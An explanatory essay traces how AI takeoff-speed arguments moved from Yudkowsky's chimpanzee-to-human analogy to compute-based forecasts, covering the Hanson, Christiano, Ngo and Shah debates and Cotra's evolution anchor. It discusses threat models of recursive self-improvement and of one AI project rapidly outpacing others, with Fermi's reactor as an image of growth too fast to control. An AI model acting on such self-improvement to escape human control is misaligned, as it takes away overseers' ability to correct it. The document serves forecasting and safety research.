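# Why AI takeoff arguments moved away from the comparison with human evolution after 2020

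## The chimp-to-human argument and the terms of the takeoff debate

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from weaker than humans at most cognitive work to far stronger. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, before the term was in use. He wrote that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Researchers have argued ever since about how long such a change would take and whether it would happen all at once or gradually.

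Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so people have argued about it using comparisons, and for years their favourite was the origin of our own species. A few million years ago, the ancestors of humans were apes with little influence on the world. Their descendants now dominate it. The hominin analogy uses that history as evidence about how suddenly AI abilities will grow (hominins are the human side of the family tree after the split from chimpanzees; older texts write "hominid"). After 2020, the leading forecasts relied instead on the computation that goes into an AI, measured trends in what AI can do, and the help AI gives to AI research, though parts of the analogy remain in the newer forecasting models.

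### The argument in four steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave the argument its most detailed early defence. Stripped down, it runs like this:

1. Little evolutionary time separates humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees: some five million years on Yudkowsky's count, somewhat more on many others.
2. In that time the brain grew about threefold, with no evident redesign.
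3. The practical gain was enormous. Humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees have not.
4. Therefore small changes to an AI may yield enormous gains too.

Five million years is a short time for natural selection to build complicated machinery. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the formulas. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a whole population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With an advantage of 1% and a population of 10,000, the mutation has a one in fifty chance of spreading and takes roughly 1,840 generations to do so. A few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. If the number is about 250,000, there was time for some 135 such steps one after another. Many unrelated mutations can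 spread at the same time, so the limit on sequential steps constrains only machinery in which each part is useless until the previous one is in place. Yudkowsky uses this limit to explain why human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and many small tweaks, rather than like a new organ.

Estimates of how much larger human brains are than chimpanzee brains vary. Yudkowsky writes that they are four times as large, while Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, writes roughly three. Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, gives 275 to 500 cubic centimetres for chimpanzees and 1,050 to 1,500 for a sample of 46 men, so the ratio runs from about two to more than five depending on which ends of the ranges are compared. The exact ratio matters little to the argument, as long as it is nowhere near a hundred.

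The gain in practical ability from chimpanzees to humans is hard to explain, because a chimpanzee and a rocket engineer differ in more than their brains. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from late 2008 in which the two men argued about its cause. Yudkowsky credited brain architecture. Since similar brains had produced vastly different power, he thought an AI redesigning itself might make steep gains alone. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, credited accumulated insights, writing that most tools need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team gave the public its first look at the computer mouse in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later without displacing anyone.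 According to a forum reader's summary, *AIFoom Debate*, both men reasoned from the same five million years of evolution. Yudkowsky inferred that the change to the brain must have been small, while Hanson inferred that evolution had no time to produce most of the difference, so culture must have done it.

Culture here means cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and improves. If it explains most of the gain, the analogy is much weaker, because a species can only start accumulating once. Vinding calls this a zero-to-one difference. He also argues persuasively that the leap in science and technology came between early humans and today's humans, long after the split from chimpanzees, and that early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn. Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection. He granted that humans may have crossed a threshold when they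 began to share knowledge, but he doubted that so young a species was already 99% of the way over it, as opposed to 10% or 0.03%. AIs that copy themselves and transfer skills to each other directly might get much further. His reply leaves open the possibility of a large future gain, but it doesn't show that the Moon landing measures what a better brain can achieve.

### Three conclusions that people run together

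The boldest conclusion is that a general AI mostly doesn't work while parts are missing, then makes a jump in ability something like the chimp-to-human transition once the last part is in place. Even in 2008, Yudkowsky said the evolutionary evidence only lightly suggested such a threshold, because many separate improvements could have added up over millions of years.

Alexander had found the case for a sudden jump convincing until he saw data from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts showing that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. If all human minds fell in a narrow range just above the chimpanzee, programs should have crossed that range quickly. Vinding makes a similar case with Elo ratings, the standard scale of chess strength. A beginner starts around 300, the best human rating ever is 2,882, and estimates for a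 perfect player are near 3,600, so most of the scale lies inside the human range. Vinding admits that chess is one narrow game, but unlike the fossils, it provides a record of machines improving.

Another conclusion is that adding more brain adds much more ability. Alexander tentatively reasons that if evolution made humans so much more intelligent in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up, like a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. Yudkowsky reached a weaker version by considering the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%, selection would favour a smaller brain if extra neurons added little thinking or extra thinking brought little benefit. Hominin brains grew instead, so both the thinking added by extra neurons and the benefit of that thinking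 must have been substantial.

He acknowledged that this reasoning gives a direction but no magnitude. He also called most of the difference between the species "almost certainly algorithmic" rather than a result of brain size. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if enlargement alone had turned an early hominin into a human, the change would have taken much less time. Variation among living people doesn't support the case for size either. Brain size correlates with measured intelligence at only about 0.3, childhood nutrition is one possible confounder, and some people have brains 25% larger than average without being superhuman.

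The argument also appeals to transfer between tasks. Human brains evolved to make bows and arrows and to outwit other humans, but people now use them to program computers. This suggests a general reasoning ability that carries over to tasks evolution never selected for, and an AI that acquired it for one purpose would have it for others. Yudkowsky also inferred that, since human brains are so poorly suited to modern work, there is plenty of room above the human level. But an ability can transfer and still be clumsy at the new task. Alexander illustrates this with a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game of building with blocks. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks, and it performs only a couple of operations a second.

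Later authors accept some of these conclusions and reject others. One can believe in transfer but reject the jump, or expect high returns to size while seeing no role for a missing part. Paul Christiano's objection that evolution was not selecting for technology applies mainly to the jump.

### Counting computation

Yudkowsky thought it "entirely pointless" to predict the arrival of AI from Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power, because the value of a given amount of hardware changes whenever the algorithms improve. The forecasts that replaced the comparison with human evolution do count hardware, so they needed some way to account for algorithmic improvement.

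A modern AI model is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and slightly adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are text split into word fragments called tokens. The amount of computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token.

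Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Training a model three times larger on three times as much data takes about nine times as much compute, or roughly 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Forecasters measure these increases in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. A ninefold increase is just under one OOM. The hominin brain roughly tripled in size, which is about half an OOM. Tom Davidson's takeoff model uses chimpanzee brain figures of this kind as inputs. In his book with Hanson, Yudkowsky asks the reader to compare the human advantage in brain volume with an AI suddenly acquiring a thousand times as much power, or three OOM.

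Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, relative to the algorithms of a fixed year. If 2026 methods needed a tenth of the FLOP that 2023 methods needed for the same result, then 10²⁵ FLOP spent in 2026 would count as 10²⁶ in 2023 terms. This only partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint. The conversion assumes that more hardware can substitute for a better algorithm, and he thought the chimp-to-human case broke that assumption because no number of chimpanzees matches one human's intellectual output. If a new algorithm does what the old one could not do at any scale, its gain can't be expressed as a multiple of compute.

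The last piece is the scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and compute grow. A common form is

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

where L is the error, P the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that remains however large the model and its data become. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to many training runs. With α at 0.3, which is close to published values, tripling the model removes about 28% of the error that comes from limited size. That is a long way from apes to astronauts. But error in predicting text is not the same thing as ability, and a steady fall in error leaves open how smoothly any particular ability arrives.

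### Speed and continuity

A "slow takeoff" can mean one that takes a few years or less, rather than the decades the term suggests. Yudkowsky allowed that getting from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence could take months or years as well as days or seconds. Hanson grouped the next great change with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He expected the transition to take "a few years at most", after which the world economy would double every week to month, compared with roughly every fifteen years at the time. Their ranges overlap, and they disagreed more about whether a single project could leave everyone else behind.

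Each model of takeoff also has its own start and end points. The same events will count as a longer takeoff if measured from when AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work than if measured from when it reaches human level.

Continuity is separate from speed. Progress is continuous if each system is only somewhat better than the one before it, and discontinuous if one is far above the trend. Hominin brain growth was continuous by this standard, at least on Yudkowsky's reading of the fossils, which he thought showed brain size rising linearly or slightly faster. The gap between living humans and chimpanzees looks like a leap partly because the species in between are extinct.

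A continuous process can also be extremely fast. Yudkowsky describes the first human-made critical nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes, enough time for fourteen doublings, or a factor of about 16,000. The growth was that slow only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge with a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the level every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. The growth would still have been continuous, but nobody would have had time to push the control rod back in.

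## Christiano's reply that evolution was not selecting for technology

In February 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published the best-known reply to the hominin analogy in his post *Takeoff speeds*. OpenAI released its first GPT language model four months later, so large language models can't be the only reason forecasters moved away from the comparison. Critics did later base another objection on these models, that an AI trained on text receives human culture directly.

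Christiano defended what he called a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander says Christiano inherited the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson, whose own forecasts had come to look dated because they started from uploaded human brains.

The general case for gradualism is that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anybody builds the very powerful one, and that the slightly worse version will already transform the economy. Chimpanzees are an awkward example for this view because they look like a slightly worse version of humans but have almost no economy.

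### What selection favoured

Christiano argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because their ancestors had little to gain from being good at it. The skills needed to find food and get along in a troop overlap only slightly with those needed to do science or build up shared knowledge. When an ability isn't selected for over millions of years, easy improvements to it can go unused. A simple change to a chimpanzee might therefore make it far better at designing tools, but we would learn little from this about how hard such improvements are to find for someone looking for them.

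At some point conditions changed, and skills that had hardly mattered began to affect who survived. Selection then favored easy improvements to those skills in quick succession. Technological ability would have jumped as a result, even though reproductive fitness might not have changed unusually fast.

Domesticated foxes are a small example of how an ability can change quickly without anyone selecting for it. Breeders in a long-running Siberian experiment chose foxes only for friendliness towards people. When the anthropologist Brian Hare tested foxes from about the 45th generation, they could also use human gestures to find hidden food. Following a pointing finger is much simpler than metallurgy, but it is one of the skills that learning from others depends on.

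Christiano gives two reasons to think evolution was not selecting for technology, even though natural selection always favours fitness and a species that has taken over the world is surely fit. Selection can't favour a skill now because it will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even if their group gains a lot.

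AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. If general reasoning ability makes an AI much more useful, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, so the ability should appear early and in a weak form. Christiano accepted that sudden shifts like evolution's often happen within a single training run, but he denied that they happen across the research community, where many teams compete to improve the same products.

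Christiano also made a Bayesian argument that limits how much the leap from apes to humans can support the view that intelligence is inherently jumpy. Even if intelligence is smooth, there is some probability q that selection neglected technology for ages and then began to favour it, which would have produced the leap anyway. The leap therefore had a probability of at least roughly q if intelligence is smooth, and at most 1 if it is jumpy, so observing it can multiply the odds on jumpiness by at most about 1/q. If q is one half, somebody who starts at 20% (odds of one to four) should end up no higher than about 33% (one to two). The bound depends on the estimate of q, and nobody has a principled way of estimating it.

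### Toddlers and apes

The argument is strongest if chimpanzees are close to humans in general problem-solving but far behind in the particular skills needed for culture. Psychologists call a version of this idea the cultural intelligence hypothesis. On this view, humans have specialised social skills, such as imitating others and reading their intentions, that appear early in childhood and let children learn what their group knows. The rival view is that humans have more general intelligence and should therefore do better at everything.

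Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested the two against each other in a 2007 study in *Science*. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool that works. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution and following someone's gaze.

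On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded in about 68% of trials, and the orangutans in 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded in about 74% of trials, and the two ape species in 33 to 36%. Under the general intelligence view, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

Other primatologists objected to the comparison. Frans de Waal and three colleagues noted in 2008 that the children interacted with their own species, with a parent nearby, while the apes had to take their cues from humans. Jamie Russell and colleagues reported in 2011 that apes raised in close contact with people did better than conventionally raised apes on the social tasks, but not on the physical ones. So some of the social gap probably reflects upbringing rather than inherited skill. This weakens the claim that humans evolved a special set of social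 abilities, but it fits reasonably well with the broader idea that a rich cultural environment accounts for much of the human advantage over apes.

The physical tasks raise a more serious worry for the takeoff debate. Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave the battery to baboons and macaques in 2012 and found that they did about as well as the great apes on many of the tasks. A test that barely separates a macaque from a chimpanzee may also miss real differences between a chimpanzee and a child. The children were also only toddlers. Adult humans are vastly better at physical reasoning than adult chimpanzees, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of that advantage comes from schooling and how much from later brain development.

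Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who puts culture at the centre of human evolution, describes a feedback loop in which useful know-how leads selection to favour bigger brains and better learning, which in turn produce more know-how. This complicates Christiano's argument because, once the loop was running, selection strongly favoured cultural ability, and the change was still enormous by evolutionary standards. He can reply that the loop began with a change in what selection favoured, and that progress was continuous from then on. Both descriptions fit what we know about the last few million years.

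### Why other species lack advanced culture

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument in detail. He accepted that chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but lack language, teaching and accurate imitation, and he considered why. Evolution may have failed to produce something that would have helped many species, or early culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are close to the human level. Ngo divided the possible explanations into three and gave each a rough probability of being the most important.

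| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful until other abilities are near the human level | 40% | Usefulness may climb steeply once those other abilities are in place |
| Selection did not directly favour the skills | 45% | Progress should be smoother if developers aim at usefulness throughout |
| The skills are too complex to acquire without those other abilities | 15% | Developers may add important skills quickly once the prerequisites exist |

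Only the 45% row supports Christiano, so slightly more than half of Ngo's probability went to explanations that favour a fast takeoff.

The case for a usefulness threshold comes partly from work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy each other. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of learners lasts for 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. That is 10 attempts when p is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore sharply increase how long knowledge survives. A reader objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive. He thought accuracy mattered more for cumulative culture, where one skill is a prerequisite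 for another.

Evolution may have failed to select for culture because an animal can't benefit from it alone. The ability to speak is useless without a listener, speakers can lie, and listeners who learn something useful may not return the favour. But other kinds of helping face the same obstacles and evolved anyway, often starting among relatives, and chimpanzees do help each other. If early culture would have been even more valuable to them than this help, it is odd that it never took hold. Ngo still rated this explanation the most likely, because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

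Nobody has run that experiment, so the 45% is a guess about what it would find. The same goes for the other two numbers.

### Whether developers could overlook something too

Even if evolution did miss something simple, Christiano's argument also requires that AI developers not make the same mistake. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Researchers have missed something big before, when much of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks. Ngo also suspected that someone looking at chimpanzees, and knowing nothing of humans, would not have predicted huge gains from cultural learning.

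AI Impacts had found that sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology, which suggests that overlooked ideas seldom cause them. Ngo thought AI might be different because training does most of the detailed design. People choose the network and the training task, but they don't understand well what the trained parameters do.

If more hardware can stand in for a missing idea, steady growth in computing power will smooth out the effect of ideas arriving irregularly. If new ideas mainly help people make use of hardware, more hardware will have built up by the time a late idea arrives, so the idea will cause a bigger jump. Ngo's best guess was that AI had been moving from the first situation towards the second.

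His other worry was that developers who want useful AI can still train it for something else. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, to predict text and hoped that broader skills would follow. If useful abilities arise as side effects of training on an easily measured task, they may arrive as abruptly as human technology did. I think this is Ngo's most damaging point, because he accepts Christiano's account of evolution and applies it to AI.

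Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that comparing human and evolutionary oversights missed the point, because what is being optimised for matters much more than how skilfully it is done. A monkey with a little early culture may have no more offspring than its neighbours, so natural selection doesn't favour it, whereas an AI with the equivalent ability is more useful, so developers keep it. Shah would expect continuous progress even from developers as clumsy as natural selection, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

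Christiano compared evolution to his own education. Someone who studies physics for years and then turns to abstract algebra will learn the algebra unusually fast. A graph of their skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but it would be strange to blame the jump on an oversight in how they had been learning algebra, since they had been learning physics.

Ngo thought that the two descriptions were roughly equivalent. He offered a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until the monkeys build one. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much more continuous than human history, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting something similar to the human case.

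Another reader wondered why Ngo had shifted only a little towards a fast takeoff. Ngo had given a 50% chance that simple changes would make animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that developers would keep finding such changes. If Christiano needs both to be true, and they are independent, he has only a 15% chance of being right. Ngo answered that there were so many considerations outside this dispute that even settling it shouldn't change anyone's view much. Shah objected to the 50% itself, arguing that there must have been simple changes or humans would not have evolved.

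### Yudkowsky's answers in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's post passage by passage in a live chat, and the two then argued about it at length. Yudkowsky explained the chimpanzee's lack of technology differently. He argued that building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and other subjects that no animal's ancestors ever dealt with. Selection would never have trained a species in each field separately, so he again credited human success to a general ability that carries over between tasks.

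Because selection had so little time, Yudkowsky concluded that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can open up a very wide range of abilities, whatever selection was favouring. Christiano's argument doesn't contradict this. It can explain why the addition came when it did, but the addition was still small and its effects large. It remains unclear whether AI developers would find such an addition early, while their systems were otherwise weak, or late, when they had a great deal of computing power ready to use.

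Yudkowsky agreed that generality should grow at least somewhat differently when people are aiming for it, and called it very plausible that the first general AI would be cruder than the first human brains. He denied that this would give the world four years, because developers could run such a system with a hundred times more computation soon after discovering it. He thought Christiano's post assumed smooth progress and defended that assumption against counterexamples without arguing for it.

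Yudkowsky also denied that a system with 95% of the technology should have even 10% of the impact. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year before it and reached a tenth of its transactions. One reader compared the AI that Yudkowsky had in mind to a steam locomotive with a missing part, which moves only as fast as people can push it until somebody fits the part. Another pointed out that real steam engines developed gradually. The early ones wasted most of their fuel and could only pump water, and it took a long series of improvements before an engine could move its own weight.

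Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast from biological estimates of computation Yudkowsky attacked later that year, then asked what would change if brain size explained most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky said that intelligence would be less frightening, because more of the same input would predictably bring more of the same result. But he didn't believe that size explained most of the difference. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than apes could, so he argued that if size were enough, some other lineage should have developed human-level intelligence long ago.

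Christiano thought that size, or neuron count, was probably the main difference. Elephants use much of their brain to run a large body, and Cotra noted that they have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion later, suggested that intelligence is less useful to an animal without hands. Christiano also pointed to birds and other primates, whose brain growth was accelerating well before humans appeared. That looks more like a long trend than a threshold between chimpanzees and people.

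As a rough check, Christiano had extended the relationship between brain size and intelligence among living humans down to a chimpanzee's brain, which gave a drop of about four standard deviations, equivalent to an IQ of 40. He thought this was close enough to real chimpanzees to take the size explanation seriously, allowing for some modest adaptations for culture. Yudkowsky replied that people with an IQ of 40 have mostly suffered some kind of damage, so they are a poor guide to what a healthy smaller brain can do. His objection is good, and extending a weak correlation so far beyond the data is also risky.

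Under questioning, Yudkowsky said he was very sure that early hominins had better brain "algorithms" than dinosaurs, but less sure that major new algorithms had appeared after the split from chimpanzees. Only the second claim concerns the few million years on which the hominin analogy rests.

Yudkowsky did propose a test, which was that if GPT-style systems stalled and needed a new architecture to get much further, that would be evidence for a difference in kind between humans and their ape ancestors. Christiano asked whether the small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3 already counted. Yudkowsky said they didn't, but that the invention of the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, would have. The test is hard to apply because he declined to say more about where the line fell, since he didn't want to help anyone find the next such idea.

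The same reticence limited Yudkowsky's exchange with Ngo that month. Ngo had by then settled on three differences between humans and chimpanzees: bigger brains, small adaptations that direct infants' attention to language and mimicry, and a rich cultural environment to grow up in. None of them required a new reasoning method. He even claimed that a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, would be superhuman at science. Yudkowsky said he had a more detailed account of what GPT-style systems lacked but would not publish it. When Ngo asked about GPT-3, Yudkowsky did grant that its abilities were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

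Shulman objected to Ngo that small gains in reliability can matter as much within one mind as they do in passing skills between minds. A chain of 100 reasoning steps succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 90% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable. Such gains could still abruptly improve an AI's programming or engineering after it had absorbed all of human culture, without depending on any secret.

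Christiano proposed settling the matter by measuring how fast people reduce the computation needed for a fixed task, or how the quality of AI output changes when spending stays the same. If AI systems were roughly doubling in capability each year under human direction, he expected AI-driven research to take over at about that pace, with the next doublings taking six months and then three. Yudkowsky replied that such measurements would be nice to have but weren't obviously relevant to anything important, and asked what anyone would put on the vertical axis.

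## Cotra's evolution anchor: natural selection as a compute estimate

Cotra had been using training compute as the vertical axis for more than a year when Yudkowsky asked what anyone would put there. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) treated natural selection as a very large computation and estimated its size. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She wrote the draft at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, with Christiano as one of her technical advisers.

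She was forecasting a date rather than the speed of a takeoff, but her way of counting shaped the takeoff models that followed.

### From compute to a date

The forecast combines four estimates: the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, how fast better algorithms reduce that need, the price of compute, and the most anybody would spend on one training run. Transformative AI becomes possible in the forecast once the biggest spender can afford the required compute.

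On a fairly optimistic estimate, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Cotra assumed spending of $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until 2040. Growth then slows until one project takes 1% of the output of the largest national economy, a ceiling she compared with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* points out that this chain contains many assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

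Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors* that the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he explains why he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible.

### Six anchors

The compute required is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, because nobody has trained such a model. Cotra found six reference points in biology and called them anchors.

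Three of Cotra's anchors start from the human brain, which she assumed performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Human designs are often less efficient than nature's, so she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much to run, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A neural network using that much computation would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and bigger networks need more training data.

The cost also depends on what she called the effective horizon. As Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains it, this is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives an answer almost at once. Running a company might not give one for years. Her formula for training compute is

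C = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP the model performs per second of its own experience, H the horizon in seconds, P the number of parameters, and K and α constants fitted to existing models. K × P^α is the number of separate lessons the model needs, and each lesson lasts H seconds. With K at 1,700, α at 0.8 and a horizon of one year, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to her median for long horizons.

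| Anchor | What it is based on | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A model of roughly brain size, with a typical horizon of 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A model of roughly brain size, with a typical horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
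| Long horizon | A model of roughly brain size, with a typical horizon of a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that its anchor gives roughly the smallest amount of compute that would work with 2020 methods. As she says, these probabilities are judgements.

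Cotra's treatment of the lifetime anchor matters for the takeoff debate because it builds gradual progress into her forecast as an assumption, so the forecast can't be evidence for it. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. She raised the estimate a thousandfold because machines learn from far more data than people do. She then excluded the lowest compute estimates, since someone would already have made a fortune if they were right, and this pushed the median up to 10²⁸ FLOP. She still gave the anchor only a 5% weight, partly because it would mean economic growth jumping directly from about 3% a year to about 30%, and she thought technology seldom advances that abruptly.

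Evolution also shaped two of Cotra's other anchors. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and that natural selection had spent hundreds of millions of generations improving animals' ability to learn. A generation lasted months or years, so it might take as long to find out which of two similar models learns better, which is why the long-horizon anchor assumes such a long horizon. The genome anchor relies on the same idea, but assumes that the search only has to cover 750 million bytes of genetic instructions. (A mouse genome is about as large, so on this view a model that learned new video games as fast as a person should have cost less than $3 million to train, but nobody had one.) The long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors together hold 35% of the total weight, and all three assume that AI developers must reproduce something that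 natural selection optimised.

### Adding up evolution

Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and she used 10¹⁶.

She then needed the total computation going on in animal brains at a typical moment. Most animals are tiny. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes, a group of small worms, are alive today. The best-studied species has around 7,500 synapses, and she credited each worm with 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying these together gives

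10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would total 7 × 10²⁴, slightly less than the nematodes' 10²⁵, and for most of evolutionary history there were no people. Cotra therefore used nematodes to represent the average ancestor. Hardly any of those worms have human descendants, but the estimate includes the computation of all of them.

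At 2020 prices, 10⁴¹ FLOP would have cost 10²⁴ dollars, about ten billion times the world's annual output. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years until it had fallen to about 10³⁶ FLOP. If the American economy grows by 3% a year, 1% of its annual output will be roughly $2 trillion by 2100. For that sum to buy 10³⁶ FLOP, a dollar would have to buy about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly seven orders of magnitude more than in 2020. Small changes in the assumed growth rates compound over eighty years, so the date at which anyone could afford the computation is very uncertain.

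### Why it works as a ceiling

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers with the same amount of computation could at worst copy its procedure, and they would probably find a better one. This argument makes evolution's total computation a soft upper bound on the amount needed. Cotra put the chance that this much computation or less would be enough at about 90%. She could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or less.

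Cotra's best evidence that AI could need less compute than evolution was how little it had already used for things that animals evolved to do. By 2020 neural networks recognised objects and controlled limbs fairly well. Yet if evolution ran at 10²⁵ FLOP per second, all of AlphaStar's training used as much compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution, which should have produced something like a very early jellyfish. She also saw obvious ways to use less compute than evolution did. Wild populations grow as large as their habitat allows, whether or not that uses compute efficiently, and luck often decides which animals survive. An engineer could use fewer animals and reduce the role of luck in testing them.

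Those savings suggest an estimate below 10⁴¹. Cotra left it there, partly to make up for things she might have missed, such as the compute needed to simulate the DNA of animals with hardly any neurons. She called this "an easy fudge". Her actual estimate is a distribution with a standard deviation of around five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards smaller amounts.

Cotra gives the evolution anchor a tenth of the weight in her forecast, and she counts any compute requirement above it as meaning no transformative AI this century. If the amount of compute in the anchor turned out to be completely out of reach, her probability of transformative AI by 2100 would therefore fall by at most ten percentage points, and her median date would hardly move.

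The bound matters more when the aim is to persuade a sceptic. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave transformative AI a two-in-three chance by 2100 and had trouble understanding anybody who put it below one in three. He relied on the projection that people would by then be able to afford as much computation as all animals in history had performed. Somebody who distrusts every other anchor can still find that projection impressive, so it matters whether 10⁴¹ covers what evolution did.

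### The world the animals lived in

The sum includes the compute for brains but not for the bodies and environment around them. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected objections of this kind. Jennifer Lin argued that rerunning evolution would require a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs at least as wide as the one evolution explored, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the world. She thought the environment might take a significant share of the compute but gave no figure.

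Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, offered two comparisons in 2022. A computer that runs the game Minecraft comfortably can perform about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and a Japanese supercomputer simulating the atmosphere had a peak of about 4 × 10¹³. The anchor is a total, so these rates have to be multiplied by a length of time to compare them with it. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that over a billion years the two machines would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They took a billion years to be 10¹⁶ seconds when it is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶, so both totals should be about three times larger. But the supercomputer simulated a day of weather in 25 minutes, using about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At that rate, simulating a billion years of weather would take only around 10²⁸ FLOP.

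None of these corrections matters much, because every version is more than ten orders of magnitude below 10⁴¹. The problem is that one Minecraft world is clearly too small for all of life.

A reply to Sempere tried more seriously to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment. If the brains need 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the environment can use another 4 × 10²⁴ without noticeably changing the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that gives every ten-metre square nearly 10¹² FLOP per second, about as much as a high-end graphics card. This might be enough for a world of monkeys and trees. But if each nematode needs detailed surroundings, at 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the total over evolutionary history rises by seven orders of magnitude to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

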